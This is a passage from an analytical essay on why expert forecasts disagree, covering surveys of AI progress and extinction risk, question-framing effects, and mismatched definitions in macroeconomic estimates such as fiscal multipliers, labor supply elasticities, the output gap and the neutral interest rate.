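The published results imply that the economists as a group expect rapid progress to add about one percentage point to growth, and that the probabilities they assign to it have a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. The formula gives 1² × 0.08² = 0.0064, which is 0.3% of the total variance of 2.23. If the economists had expected rapid progress to add ten points instead, the same disagreement about its probability would have contributed 0.64, more than the 0.36 that comes from disagreement within scenarios.

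Disagreement about AI progress matters little in the survey because most economists think even rapid progress would have a limited effect on growth by 2030. Among people who expect an enormous effect, disagreement about the probability of rapid progress would matter a great deal, and Cunningham could be right about this group.

The same calculation weakens another piece of evidence against him. In February 2026 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of experts, asked a shorter version of the same questions. The median economist there gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the main survey, but the two groups' economic forecasts hardly differed. If rapid progress adds only one percentage point to growth, making it ten percentage points more likely should raise a forecast by just 0.1 points, which is too small a difference to detect with so few respondents.

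Evidence should eventually help to decide between these accounts. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) traces the spread in published growth forecasts to three specific assumptions, each of which leads to predictions that are testable now. People will also be able to check the survey's 2030 forecasts against official statistics. But growth of 2.5% alone won't show whether AI progressed slowly or the economy absorbed it slowly, so someone will also have to judge which scenario came true.

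### What the scenarios left open

The survey result depends on economists having imagined roughly the same AI when they read the same scenario. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the economists may not have done so. Each scenario combines several abilities, from research and coding to robotics, and the instructions told respondents to choose the best overall match. One economist may have pictured rapid progress with excellent robots, and another with excellent software and clumsy robots. Or one may have pictured AI that only just qualified as rapid progress, while another pictured AI far beyond that threshold. If their growth forecasts differed for this reason, the analysis would count a disagreement about AI, or about the meaning of "rapid", as a disagreement about economics.

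Karger and colleagues reply that the written explanations show a fairly consistent pattern. Respondents who departed from the scenario descriptions most often assumed faster progress in cognitive tasks and slower progress in robotics, and did not imagine wildly different kinds of AI. The researchers therefore think ambiguity accounts for little of the disagreement.

This reply is reasonable but incomplete. People can depart from a description in the same direction but by very different amounts. The pattern also doesn't show how far beyond the threshold for rapid progress each respondent imagined AI to be. Respondents may not have written down such assumptions, especially if they didn't notice making them.

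In the published figures, disagreement within scenarios accounts for 16.1% of the variance. Forecasts for rapid progress contribute only 5.6 percentage points of that, because economists consider rapid progress unlikely. Even if different readings of "rapid" caused all 5.6 points, the other 10.5 would remain.

Some of those 10.5 points could also come from disagreement about AI progress, because the analysis treats slow and moderate progress as one scenario. An economist who thinks slow progress is much more likely than moderate progress will expect lower growth in the combined scenario than one who thinks the opposite, even if they agree about the economics. The median growth forecasts for the two scenarios differ by 0.6 percentage points. If half of the economists had been certain of slow progress and half of moderate progress, the split would have produced a variance of 0.3² = 0.09, or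 about 4% of the total. The real figure must be much lower, since few economists were close to certain.

Disagreement about AI could outweigh disagreement about economics only if both of these extreme assumptions were close to the truth, or if economists also read the slow and moderate scenarios very differently. That is possible but unlikely. These economists probably do disagree mainly about economics, but the ratio of more than 50 to 1 overstates how clear this is.

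### The forecasts that did not fit together

Some respondents contradicted themselves. Suppose an economist expects growth of 3% with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, but also gives a 30% chance to rapid progress, in which case she expects 6%. For her overall average to be 3%, she must expect about 1.7% without rapid progress. The gap between the two scenarios makes the standard deviation nearly 2 points, even if she is certain what growth would be in each, so it cannot be the 1 point she gave.

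Karger and colleagues removed such cases from the variance analysis. They report removing 11% to 21% of economists' forecasts, depending on the question and year, although an appendix table gives lower shares, from 6% to 16%. The inconsistency in these forecasts may come from the economists' beliefs or from fitting a standard curve to only three percentiles.

The removals may have affected the result, because this kind of inconsistency is more likely among people who give rapid progress a high probability and expect it to change the economy a lot. Their overall forecasts depend most on their beliefs about AI, so leaving them out could make disagreement about AI look less important than it is. The analysis also capped growth at 10% a year to limit the influence of outliers, which reduced the weight of anyone who expected explosive growth.

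These inconsistencies also count somewhat against the view that experts simply hold different beliefs and report them. An expert whose answers contradict each other may not have had a settled forecast before taking the survey.

### Where an official statistic stops being enough

Even GDP may not be well defined in every future forecasters must consider. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that some respondents who expected the highest growth doubted that US GDP would still be a relevant measure in a radically changed world. They wondered whether economic activity in space would count towards it, and some thought the United States might no longer exist. Economists' growth forecasts vary most under rapid progress, so the official definition may be least reliable where the forecasts differ most.

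For more ordinary futures, the forecasts may agree more than the experts' beliefs do. The median forecast for 2030 was between 2.4% and 2.5% in every group, including the general public, close to the 2.4% average growth of the previous five years. The survey displayed the historical data prominently next to the questions, and Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have relied on it too heavily. If so, some of the agreement came from how the survey presented the question.

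## The view that the wording of the question produces the numbers

Unlike GDP forecasters, experts estimating when machines will outperform people at everything have no historical series to use. They may have to build an answer from what the questionnaire provides, such as its examples and the years or percentages it mentions. If they do, their estimates largely reflect the questionnaire.

Some evidence suggests that AI researchers are in this position. In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which found the 70-year gap between tasks and occupations, only 10.3% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, lists experts' inconsistency across framings first among its limitations in the AI Impacts FAQ.

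### Two ways to ask for the same date

A framing effect is easy to confuse with the effect of a vague definition. A vague definition leaves experts several quantities they could legitimately estimate, whereas a framing effect can occur even when there is only one. The chance that a fair coin lands heads ten times in a row is exactly 1 in 1,024, but people might still guess a different probability when asked for a percentage than when asked for "1 in X".

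ESPAI includes an experiment that comes close to isolating a framing effect. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to one of two question formats. In the fixed-years format, respondents gave the probability that a milestone would be feasible within a set number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. In the fixed-probabilities format, they gave the number of years until that probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. Both formats elicit points on the same curve, which plots an expert's probability that the milestone will be feasible against the number of years allowed. An expert who sees an even chance within 20 years should therefore answer "50%" when given 20 years and "20 years" when given 50%.

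The survey called the milestone in its tasks question high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The 50% point for HLMI was 17 years away in the half given fixed probabilities and 34 years away in the half given fixed years. Both halves read the same definition of HLMI, so the definition's vagueness cannot by itself explain the gap.

Asking about fixed years also produced later predictions in the 2016 and 2022 rounds. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 round, reports framing effects in every prediction question and in the pilot studies. The effect therefore isn't limited to grand events like HLMI, since ESPAI also asks about some fairly concrete milestones, such as folding laundry.

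Some of the gap may come from the analysis. Nobody in the fixed-years half stated a 50% date, so the researchers estimated it from a curve fitted to each person's three answers. But the formats could also suggest different things to respondents. Asking when an event will be 90% likely implies that it will almost certainly happen some day, which might lead people to give earlier dates, while a list of years ending at 50 doesn't imply this.

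### Five per cent or one in fifteen million

A far larger effect turned up in a survey of the public. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated the chances of human extinction and other disasters. The organizers also surveyed 912 college graduates, who gave their answers in per cent. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample first read ten examples of probabilities. These included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning at some point in one's life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the X in "1 in X". The organizers' 2023 report, *Forecasting Existential Risks*, gives these medians:

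| Event by 2100 | Median answer in per cent | Median answer as "1 in X" | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The estimates fell by nearly six orders of magnitude. Human extinction is about as clearly defined as a forecast event can be, so differing definitions are a poor explanation for the drop.

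The follow-up changed both the format of the answer and the examples. The new medians are quite close to the odds of the newborn becoming president, so respondents may have taken their scale from the list. The old medians may equally have come from respondents thinking in whole numbers between 0 and 100. To separate the two influences, researchers would have to show some people the examples and ask for a percentage, and ask others for "1 in X" without the examples.

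Wording also does not always have effects this large. Forecasting Research Institute and Morris (2023) note in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that researchers have long known tiny probability estimates to be unstable. People mostly treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but give it too much weight once someone makes them think about it. ESPAI's two date formats produced answers that differed by a factor of two, which is serious but far less than 750,000.

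Nor are the lower answers necessarily better. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates a tiny risk has really calculated the risk on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. The full probability of a disaster X, given an argument A, is

P(X) = P(X | A sound) × P(A sound) + P(X | A flawed) × P(A flawed)

Suppose someone has an argument that AI has a 1 in 30 million chance of causing extinction. If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and extinction would have a 1 in 1,000 chance in that case, this possibility alone adds a risk of 1 in a million, 30 times the original estimate. Standing by 1 in 30 million therefore takes extraordinary confidence in the reasons for dismissing the risk, which the median college graduate probably didn't have. But the calculation gives no reason to go as high as 2%.

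### Grace's defence of the survey answers

If AI researchers are as suggestible as these graduates, ESPAI's median of 5% for extinction or a similarly severe outcome could reflect almost any underlying belief. Grace gives several replies in the FAQ, some better than others.

She argues that someone whose real guess was 0.0001%, and who felt obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0 or 1 rather than 5. This counts against the idea that respondents round their beliefs to the nearest convenient number, but not against the idea that they have no real guess to round. A researcher who thinks of extinction as "unlikely but worth worrying about" might pick 5% on a scale from 0 to 100 because it seems to fit that description, and might pick 1 in 100,000 on another scale for the same reason. The graduates' median for extinction from any cause was 5% in one format and 1 in 15 million in the other,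 so people who would give a tiny probability in one format can evidently give 5% in another.

Her point about the rest of the distribution is stronger. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Someone who writes 50% is unlikely to mean one in a million, and it would be odd if the researchers who answered 5% were confused but those who answered 10% or 50% were not. So at least a large minority of the researchers seem to think the risk is substantial, whatever the exact number.

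Grace also says that she knows of only one study that has observed the "1 in X" effect, and that even if the effect proved common, it would still be unclear whether the lower answers were more reliable. She is right about reliability, for the reason Ord and colleagues give. The lack of other studies observing the effect mostly shows how little anyone had tested it. The median stayed at 5% or 10% across four variants of ESPAI's question about extremely bad outcomes, but these variants changed the content of the question and not the scale.

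Her last argument is that respondents who had given the subject "a lot" or "a great deal" of thought gave estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of other respondents. If a better sense of rare events made people sharply lower their estimates, those who had thought hard about the subject should have given lower ones. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a separate survey of AI experts, similarly found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe.

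This is weak evidence because it compares different people. Researchers who already find AI frightening have more reason to think and read about it, so their higher estimates may have led to the extra thought rather than resulted from it. They will also have seen other people's published percentages. A better test would follow the same researchers as they learn more.

One of Grace's findings can also support the view that the wording produces the numbers. Respondents who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little" had a median of 5%, the same as the whole sample. She uses this, convincingly, to show that the result isn't due to worried enthusiasts. But the "very little" option came with the example "I can't remember thinking about this". If people who have barely considered a question give the same median as everyone else, the wording may partly determine the answers.

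### What share of the panel will say so

LEAP, the recurring expert survey, had a different problem with wording in November 2025. Its first report said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) pointed out that LEAP had instead asked what percentage of its panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each of three scenarios as the best match for the general level of progress. LEAP had never asked for the probability of rapid progress.

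These are different quantities. Bouchard compares the question with asking what share of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain volcano has erupted. The share will be close to 0% or 100%, so two people who think an eruption is 49% and 51% likely might answer 0% and 100%. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

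The pseudonymous writer titotal, in *explaining a subtle but important error in the leap survey*, distinguishes three questions: how likely rapid progress is, how likely the panel is to pick "rapid" as its most common answer, and what share of the panel will pick it. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress is 23% likely, that the panel would choose "rapid" with a probability of 90% if progress really was rapid, and with a probability of 20% if it wasn't. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

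0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 ≈ 0.36

so the expert should answer 36% to the question about the panel's choice, despite believing 23%.

The best answer to the question about shares also depends on the scoring rule. If the same expert expects 90% of panelists to pick "rapid" after rapid progress and 20% otherwise, the expected share is again 36%, which is the best answer under a rule that penalizes squared errors. Under a rule that penalizes absolute errors, the best answer is the median, 20%. LEAP uses squared errors, according to titotal, who doubts that anyone worked this out during a long survey. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, said he had misread the question.

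By 2 December 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute had changed the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Its staff still defended the question, arguing that people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, so a direct question about progress could not be scored, while anyone can count the panel's votes. And if respondents expect the panel to be unanimous and correct, the average expected share equals the probability of rapid progress. But nobody knows how many respondents expected that, or how many simply gave their own probability.

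The three questions have different correct answers, so this is not strictly a framing effect. It is more like the case of the analysts who derived different estimands from one question about red cards. Bouchard's other complaint does concern framing. The "slow" scenario already included household robots that could load a dishwasher, and because no slower scenario was offered, respondents may have come to see considerable progress as the minimum. Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, replied that "best matching" also covers progress slower than the slow scenario, and that some respondents thought AI had already reached that scenario. Neither can show how much the choice of scenarios mattered without testing a second version of the question. Murphy said LEAP would include such tests.

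### When everyone reads the same question

Differences in wording cannot directly explain a spread among people who all read the same question. In the XPT, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, while three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. People who make up numbers on the spot might give widely different answers to the same question, but random variation would not put one group's estimates consistently above the other's.

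*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, hardly moved either side's views. The organizers had expected the two groups to converge. Improvised numbers should have drifted, so the lack of movement suggests that the participants had real beliefs, though some may just have been reluctant to abandon a number they had defended for months.

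A weaker version of the view fits this evidence better. Experts may have fairly stable attitudes, such as thinking AI is more dangerous than most of their colleagues do, but no settled way of turning them into numbers. The format would then strongly affect the level of the estimates without creating all the differences between people. Comparisons within one format could still be informative. In ESPAI, even the 34 years from the slower format in 2023 was shorter than the 37 years from both formats combined in 2022, so the change of format cannot explain the whole shift towards earlier dates.

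Comparisons between separate surveys are much less reliable. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard of people attending an event about AI risk. The survey adapted ESPAI's extinction question and let people choose from ranges of probabilities. The median answer before the event fell in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among the researchers ESPAI surveyed. The answer format may have contributed to the difference, but so may the self-selected audience, the changed question and more than two years of AI progress between the surveys.

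### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) give the best-known statement of the sceptics' practical conclusion in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They say a forecaster can justify a probability in three ways. One is to use the record of similar events, as car insurers do, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. Another is to calculate it from a trusted model, as astronomers do for asteroid impacts, but nobody has such a model of AI. That leaves personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

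A good track record doesn't help much, they argue, because ordinary scoring rules barely penalize a forecaster for exaggerating small risks. They imagine a forecaster F who always gives the true probability and a forecaster G who does the same but never goes below a small floor ε, such as 1%. The two forecast separate sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. G's average score is worse by an amount of order ε² under the logarithmic rule and ε³ under the Brier score, which uses squared errors. Scores vary far more than that by chance. The number of forecasts needed to tell F from G therefore grows as 1/ε⁴ under the logarithmic rule and 1/ε⁶ under the Brier score. For a floor of 1%, that is about a hundred million and a trillion forecasts, respectively.

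Those figures are so large partly because F and G forecast different events. If they forecast the same ones, luck would affect both their scores in mostly the same way, and roughly a hundred thousand forecasts would be enough. That is still far more than one person could realistically make, so no individual's track record could show whether the graduates' 2% or their 1 in 30 million was closer to the truth.

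Most of this case would stand even if experts gave identical answers in every format, because their answers would still be guesses. The framing experiments suggest that these guesses may also be unstable. Whether governments should therefore ignore the numbers is a separate question. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, defends assigning probabilities to such events and using them in policy. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible. A reader of their essay objected that if nobody knows the risk, policies should arguably also help if it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict people's freedom, but that is a political principle and does not follow from the unreliability of the estimates.

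They are more favourable to forecasts of AI milestones, where forecasters can build a relevant track record. ESPAI found framing effects in these forecasts too, but once a milestone arrives or fails to arrive, researchers can check whether asking about fixed years or fixed probabilities gave the better dates.

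## Macroeconomic estimates: what remains after the quantities are matched

Macroeconomics offers a fairly clean test of whether defining a quantity more precisely narrows the spread of estimates. Economists publish their methods, so a reader can often work out what each number measures and convert one kind into another. Most of the estimates also come from data and models, so the wording of questionnaires matters little.

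### Three multipliers from one stimulus

A government spending multiplier is how many dollars GDP rises for each extra dollar the government spends. *What fiscal policy is most effective?* (Gechert 2013) describes three common ways to calculate it. The impact multiplier divides the immediate rise in GDP by the immediate rise in spending. The peak multiplier divides the largest rise in GDP at any time by the initial rise in spending. The cumulative multiplier divides the total rise in GDP over several years by the total extra spending over the same years.

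Suppose a stimulus has these effects, in billions of dollars, compared with what would have happened without it:

| Year | Extra government spending | Extra GDP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 80 |
| 2 | 80 | 120 |
| 3 | 60 | 40 |

The impact multiplier is 80/100 = 0.8, the peak multiplier is 120/100 = 1.2, and the cumulative multiplier is 240/240 = 1.0. Three economists who accept every figure in the table could report that the stimulus raised GDP by less than it cost, more than it cost, or exactly what it cost.

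Economists whose estimates differ might also be studying different policies. Ramey (2011), in *Can Government Purchases Stimulate the Economy?*, calls the multiplier "a nebulous concept" because it depends on what the government buys, how long the extra spending lasts and how the government pays for it. She reports that even within one family of models, the short-run multiplier can range from −2.5 to 1.2. The lowest value comes from a temporary spending increase that the government pays for immediately with taxes that discourage work.

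Differences in definition explain less of the spread than one might expect. Gechert collected 1,063 multiplier estimates from 104 studies, covering tax cuts and transfers as well as spending. Peak multipliers were about 0.3 higher than cumulative ones when he held other features of the studies constant. Yet the standard deviation was 0.77 for all the estimates and 0.75 for the cumulative ones alone, so putting every study on the cumulative definition would hardly have narrowed the spread.

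Gechert then accounted for the type of policy, the type of model, the number of years and the country's imports, and gave each study its own adjustment. Together, these explained about 41% of the variance. The remaining variation has a standard deviation of about 0.59, which is still large for a quantity that averages 0.85.

Ramey studied a much narrower target, a temporary increase in US government purchases financed by borrowing. She concluded that the multiplier was probably between 0.8 and 1.5, though reasonable people could argue that the data did not rule out 0.5 or 2.0. She also found that estimates varied almost as much within studies as between them. Even one team using one definition often couldn't settle on a number, so much of the spread reflects uncertainty rather than disagreement between camps. In a later review, *Ten Years After the Financial Crisis* (2019), she put most estimates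 of the average spending multiplier between 0.6 and 1.

Some of the remaining spread comes from disagreement about how to isolate the effect of government spending. Governments often spend more when the economy is weak, so a simple comparison can make spending look harmful. Narrative studies use historical documents to find spending changes unrelated to the state of the economy. Other studies statistically remove the influence of the business cycle from government budget figures. Gechert found that the second approach gave multipliers about 1.0 lower than the narrative approach, with other features held constant. Both approaches are meant to measure the effect of spending on GDP, so at least one of them doesn't work well.

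Another part of the spread is probably real. *AI Meets Fiscal Policy* (Das, Furceri and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to find suitable spending changes in country reports going back to 1952, then estimated cumulative multipliers for 64 countries using the same method. The median was 0.74 after one year and 0.67 after two, but the middle half of the countries ranged from about 0 to 1.5. Some of that range must be noise, since the data for each country are limited. But the multipliers were also systematically larger in downturns, under fixed exchange rates and in countries that trade less. So even when everyone uses the cumulative formula, "the multiplier" is not fully defined without a country and a date.

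### One labor supply dispute that ended and one that did not

The elasticity of labor supply is the percentage by which work changes when take-home pay changes by 1%. If it is 0.5, a 10% rise in pay leads people to work 5% more. Microeconomists usually estimate it from events such as tax reforms that affect only some workers. Macroeconomists compare whole countries, or look at how much employment changes between booms and recessions, and they have tended to get much larger estimates.

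Edward Prescott estimated a labor supply elasticity of 3 from differences in working hours between countries, nine times the 0.33 that Steven Davis and Magnus Henrekson estimated from similar data. In *Are Micro and Macro Labor Supply Elasticities Consistent?*, Chetty, Guren and colleagues (2011) attribute almost all of the difference to how elasticity was defined. Prescott reported a Frisch elasticity, which describes how people respond to a temporary change in pay. Davis and Henrekson reported a Hicksian elasticity, which describes the response to a lasting change when people are made neither richer nor poorer overall. A temporary rise in pay gives people a reason to work more now and rest later, which a lasting rise does not.

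Chetty and colleagues also report a Hicksian elasticity of 0.70 based on Prescott's data. On the same definition, the two estimates are 0.70 and 0.33. They still differ by a factor of about two, but the gap has shrunk from 2.67 to 0.37.

Chetty and colleagues went on to compare micro and macro estimates more generally. They separated lasting from temporary changes in pay, and the hours of people who have jobs from the number of people who work at all. These are the averages:

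| Response | Micro estimate | Macro estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lasting change, hours per worker | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Lasting change, employment | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Lasting change, total hours | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Temporary change, hours per worker | 0.54 | 0.54 (assumed) |
| Temporary change, employment | 0.28 | 2.30 |
| Temporary change, total hours | 0.82 | 2.84 |

For lasting changes, micro and macro estimates no longer conflict, though the agreement depends partly on a correction. The raw micro estimates for hours per worker averaged only 0.12, but Chetty and colleagues use 0.30 because people often don't bother to change their hours after a small tax change. Without their correction, the micro total would be 0.38. That is still fairly close to the macro estimate of 0.51, given that they regard differences of about 0.1 as possible noise.

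Micro and macro estimates of how much employment responds to a temporary change in pay differ by a factor of eight. If pay fell by 10% for a short time, employment would fall by about 3% according to the micro evidence and by 23% according to the macro estimate. Noise is unlikely to explain the gap, because all fifteen micro studies that Chetty and colleagues considered gave elasticities below 0.45.

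The macro figure, however, is inferred from models. Chetty and colleagues took the total elasticity that three business-cycle models need to reproduce the observed swings in hours, which averages 2.84, and subtracted 0.54 for hours per worker, leaving 2.30. In these models, employment falls in a recession because many people choose not to work while pay is low. If employers are instead laying off people who would rather keep their jobs, employment can swing widely even when the elasticity is small. In that case 2.30 measures something other than how workers respond to pay, which is a problem of validity rather than a poor estimate of the right quantity.

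Good evidence supports this reading. Micro studies find that men of prime working age hardly respond to pay when deciding whether to work, yet their employment fluctuates a lot over the business cycle. Chetty and colleagues describe a simulation in which researchers fed actual tax reforms into a leading macro model. The model's predictions came fairly close to the observed employment effects of lasting tax changes, but were about ten times too large for temporary ones.

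Matching the definitions removed the part of the dispute that was about words and showed economists what they still disagreed about. They could stop arguing about "the" elasticity and ask why employment falls so much in recessions.

### The output gap, which changes after the fact

The output gap is the difference between an economy's actual output and its potential output. Central banks watch it because inflation is likely to rise when an economy runs above potential. Estimates of the gap cannot be matched by choosing the right entry in a table, as the elasticities can, because potential output is a construct and every estimate of it depends on a model.

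Most methods start from the same equation:

q = μ + z

Here q is the logarithm of actual output, μ is its trend and z is the gap. Only q is known, so a model has to estimate the trend. Suppose output is 102. A model that puts the trend at 100 gives a gap of +2%, which suggests raising interest rates, while one that puts it at 103 gives a gap of about −1%, which suggests cutting them. The GDP figure alone cannot show which is right.

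Orphanides and van Norden's working paper *The Unreliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time* (2001) applied eight methods of estimating the output gap to US data from 1965 to 1997. The simplest fitted a straight line to output. Others used a curve, a line with a bend in 1973, or a trend that could vary over time, and two also used inflation to help estimate the trend. The methods often gave very different gaps for the same quarter.

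Orphanides and van Norden then used each method to estimate the gap in every quarter twice, once with only the data available at the time and once with the data available in 2000. Because the method and the quarter are the same, rival ideas of potential output cannot explain any difference between the two estimates. The revisions were about as large as the gaps themselves. The correlation between the early and final estimates was 0.89 for the best methods and only 0.49 for the Hodrick–Prescott filter, a popular way of smoothing economic data. The errors also persisted, so a central bank that misjudged the gap in one quarter would probably misjudge it in the same direction in the next.

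Official estimates, which also draw on the judgement of staff economists, did no better. For the 1980s and early 1990s, the typical revision to the Federal Reserve staff's estimates was 2.84 percentage points, larger than the gap's own standard deviation of 2.44.

Corrections to the GDP data caused less than half of the problem. The main difficulty was that nobody can tell where a trend is going while it may be changing. US growth slowed after 1973, but Orphanides and van Norden judge that economists could not reasonably have put a bend in the trend before 1977. Until then, an economist using a straight line would have mistaken part of a lasting slowdown for a temporary slump. Methods that used inflation were no more reliable than the others.

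Researchers disagree about whether the Federal Reserve's estimates have improved since then. A 2016 study found that they had become more reliable from the mid-1990s. *The Federal Reserve's output gap* finds a much smaller improvement after accounting for revisions that followed the global financial crisis. The estimates no longer tend to be too low, as they did in the 1980s, but the revisions are still as large as the gap.

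It is hard to tell whether this remaining error comes from the definition of potential output or from ignorance of the facts. If potential output is whatever trend a method finds in the complete record, its value for this quarter depends partly on what the economy does over the next several years. An economist can therefore define it precisely and still not know this quarter's value when it is needed.

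### The same interest rate, both too high and too low

Central banks have a similar problem with the neutral interest rate, or r-star, the rate that neither slows nor stimulates the economy. Economists usually state it in real terms, after subtracting inflation. Estimates of the US real neutral rate for the end of 2025 ranged from below 1% to above 3%.

Part of this range comes from differences in what the estimates measure. The highest estimate came from yields on inflation-protected government bonds. The St. Louis Fed's *Comparing the FOMC’s Estimate of R-Star with Alternative Estimates* notes that these yields include risk premiums, the extra return that investors demand for taking risks. A bond yield can therefore exceed the neutral rate even if investors estimate the neutral rate correctly. The premiums are hard to correct for because they can't be observed separately either.

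Estimates can also refer to different time horizons. In August 2026 the Federal Reserve's policy rate was between 3.50% and 3.75%. According to Reuters' *One neutral rate estimate suggests Fed's policy stance is accommodative, paper says* (2026), that was perhaps half a percentage point above Fed policymakers' estimate of the long-run neutral rate, which would mean policy was holding the economy back. But new research from the San Francisco Fed implied that the same rate was probably below the medium-run neutral rate, and so was stimulating the economy.

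The two conclusions need not conflict. A long-run estimate describes the rate that would be neutral once temporary disturbances have passed, while a medium-run estimate takes more account of current conditions. The San Francisco Fed's *Assessing a Medium-Run Natural Rate of Interest* argues that the medium-run rate would have signaled the need for lower interest rates early in the pandemic, before inflation and unemployment had moved. Economists can accept both estimates and still disagree about which one should guide policy.

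Two estimates of the neutral rate for the same date can also be mismatched because one was made at the time and the other later, with hindsight. Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the New York Fed, calls comparing them an apples-to-oranges comparison.

Among long-run estimates, the gap is fairly small. The policymakers' figure is roughly 3.1% before subtracting inflation, or 1.1% in real terms if inflation is at the Fed's 2% target. Ryser, in *US Neutral Rate Likely To Remain Low*, reports that the economist Łukasz Rachel put the real rate for safe assets in advanced economies at about 0% to 1.2% in 2025. The policymakers' real figure falls within that range, though the two estimates are not of quite the same quantity, since one concerns the United States and the other a group of countries.

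Matching the horizon has removed much of the disagreement, but the overlap is less reassuring than it looks because each estimate is still extremely uncertain. *Survey Measures of the Natural Rate of Interest* puts the standard errors of model-based estimates as high as several percentage points. With a standard error of 2 points, a 95% interval around an estimate of 1% would run from about −3% to 5%.

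### How much AI will add to productivity

Published estimates of AI's effect on productivity also measure different quantities. Karger and colleagues, whose survey of economists found more disagreement about AI's effects than about its progress, summarize several. Acemoglu's estimate of 0.07 percentage points a year is for total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, expects AI to add 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to labor productivity, or output per hour worked, in economies highly exposed to AI. The Penn Wharton Budget Model projects that productivity and GDP will be 1.5% higher by 2035 than they would have been without AI.

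The Penn Wharton figure is a change in level, so comparing it with the others requires converting it to an annual rate. It averages about 0.15 points a year over the ten years from 2025, but the effect later fades. The model's projected total gain is 3.7% by 2075, so AI adds only about 0.05 points a year between 2035 and 2075.

Converting TFP to labor productivity takes an assumption about investment. Better technology raises output per hour directly, and it also encourages firms to buy more equipment, which raises output per hour again. In the standard formula,

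growth in labor productivity = growth in TFP + α × growth in capital per hour worked

where α is capital's share of income, roughly one-third. If firms invest enough to keep capital growing as fast as output, capital per hour grows at the same rate as labor productivity. Labor productivity growth is then TFP growth divided by 1 − α, or 1.5 times as large. Acemoglu's 0.07 points becomes about 0.1.

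The summary includes two other estimates of the gain in TFP, 0.25 to 0.6 points a year from an earlier OECD study and 0.5 to 1.3 from Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. The last column of the table converts all the estimates to points of labor productivity a year, treating Penn Wharton's gain as a gain in labor productivity.

| Estimate | As published | Rough equivalent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acemoglu | 0.07 points a year of TFP | 0.1 |
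| Penn Wharton | Level 1.5% higher by 2035 | 0.15 |
| OECD, earlier study | 0.25 to 0.6 points a year of TFP | 0.4 to 0.9 |
| OECD, labor productivity | 0.4 to 1.3 points a year | 0.4 to 1.3 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.5 to 1.3 points a year of TFP | 0.8 to 2.0 |

The conversion brings Acemoglu's estimate close to Penn Wharton's, and the two OECD studies' estimates close to each other, but it does not narrow the full range. The lowest estimate, Acemoglu's, and the highest, the top of Aghion and Bunel's range, were both already in TFP, so the conversion multiplies both by 1.5 and the higher is still about 19 times the lower. Even the bottom of Aghion and Bunel's range is about 7 times Acemoglu's estimate.

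Much of that gap comes from different factual assumptions about how much work AI will take over. Acemoglu's 0.07 points a year adds up to about 0.7% over ten years, which implies an average saving of roughly 15% on the 4.6% of tasks he expects firms to automate. With the same saving per task, a gain of 0.6 points a year would require AI to take over about 40% of tasks. Aghion and Bunel's range likewise depends on how many tasks firms can profitably automate and how quickly they do it.

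One mismatch remains after the conversion, because "AI" can mean different things. Aghion and Bunel rely on estimates of which tasks GPT-4, a model from 2023, could do with additional software. Later models can do far more. An economist who expects a small gain from GPT-4 and another who expects a large one from its successors may not disagree, even if both state their answers in points of TFP a year.

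### When economists agree

Estimates can lie close together while each remains very uncertain, as with the neutral rate. This matters because economists often use disagreement as a stand-in for uncertainty when they have forecasters' best estimates but not their full probability distributions. In *Measuring Forecast Uncertainty by Disagreement* (2010), Kajal Lahiri and Xuguang Sheng worked out when this is justified.

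They divide a forecaster's error into a part that is peculiar to that forecaster and a part that all forecasters share, because none of them foresaw a shock such as a war or a financial crisis. This gives

uncertainty = disagreement + expected variance of shared shocks

with uncertainty and disagreement both measured as variances. Disagreement is part of uncertainty here, since a forecaster should allow for her own individual mistakes as well as for shocks that would surprise everyone.

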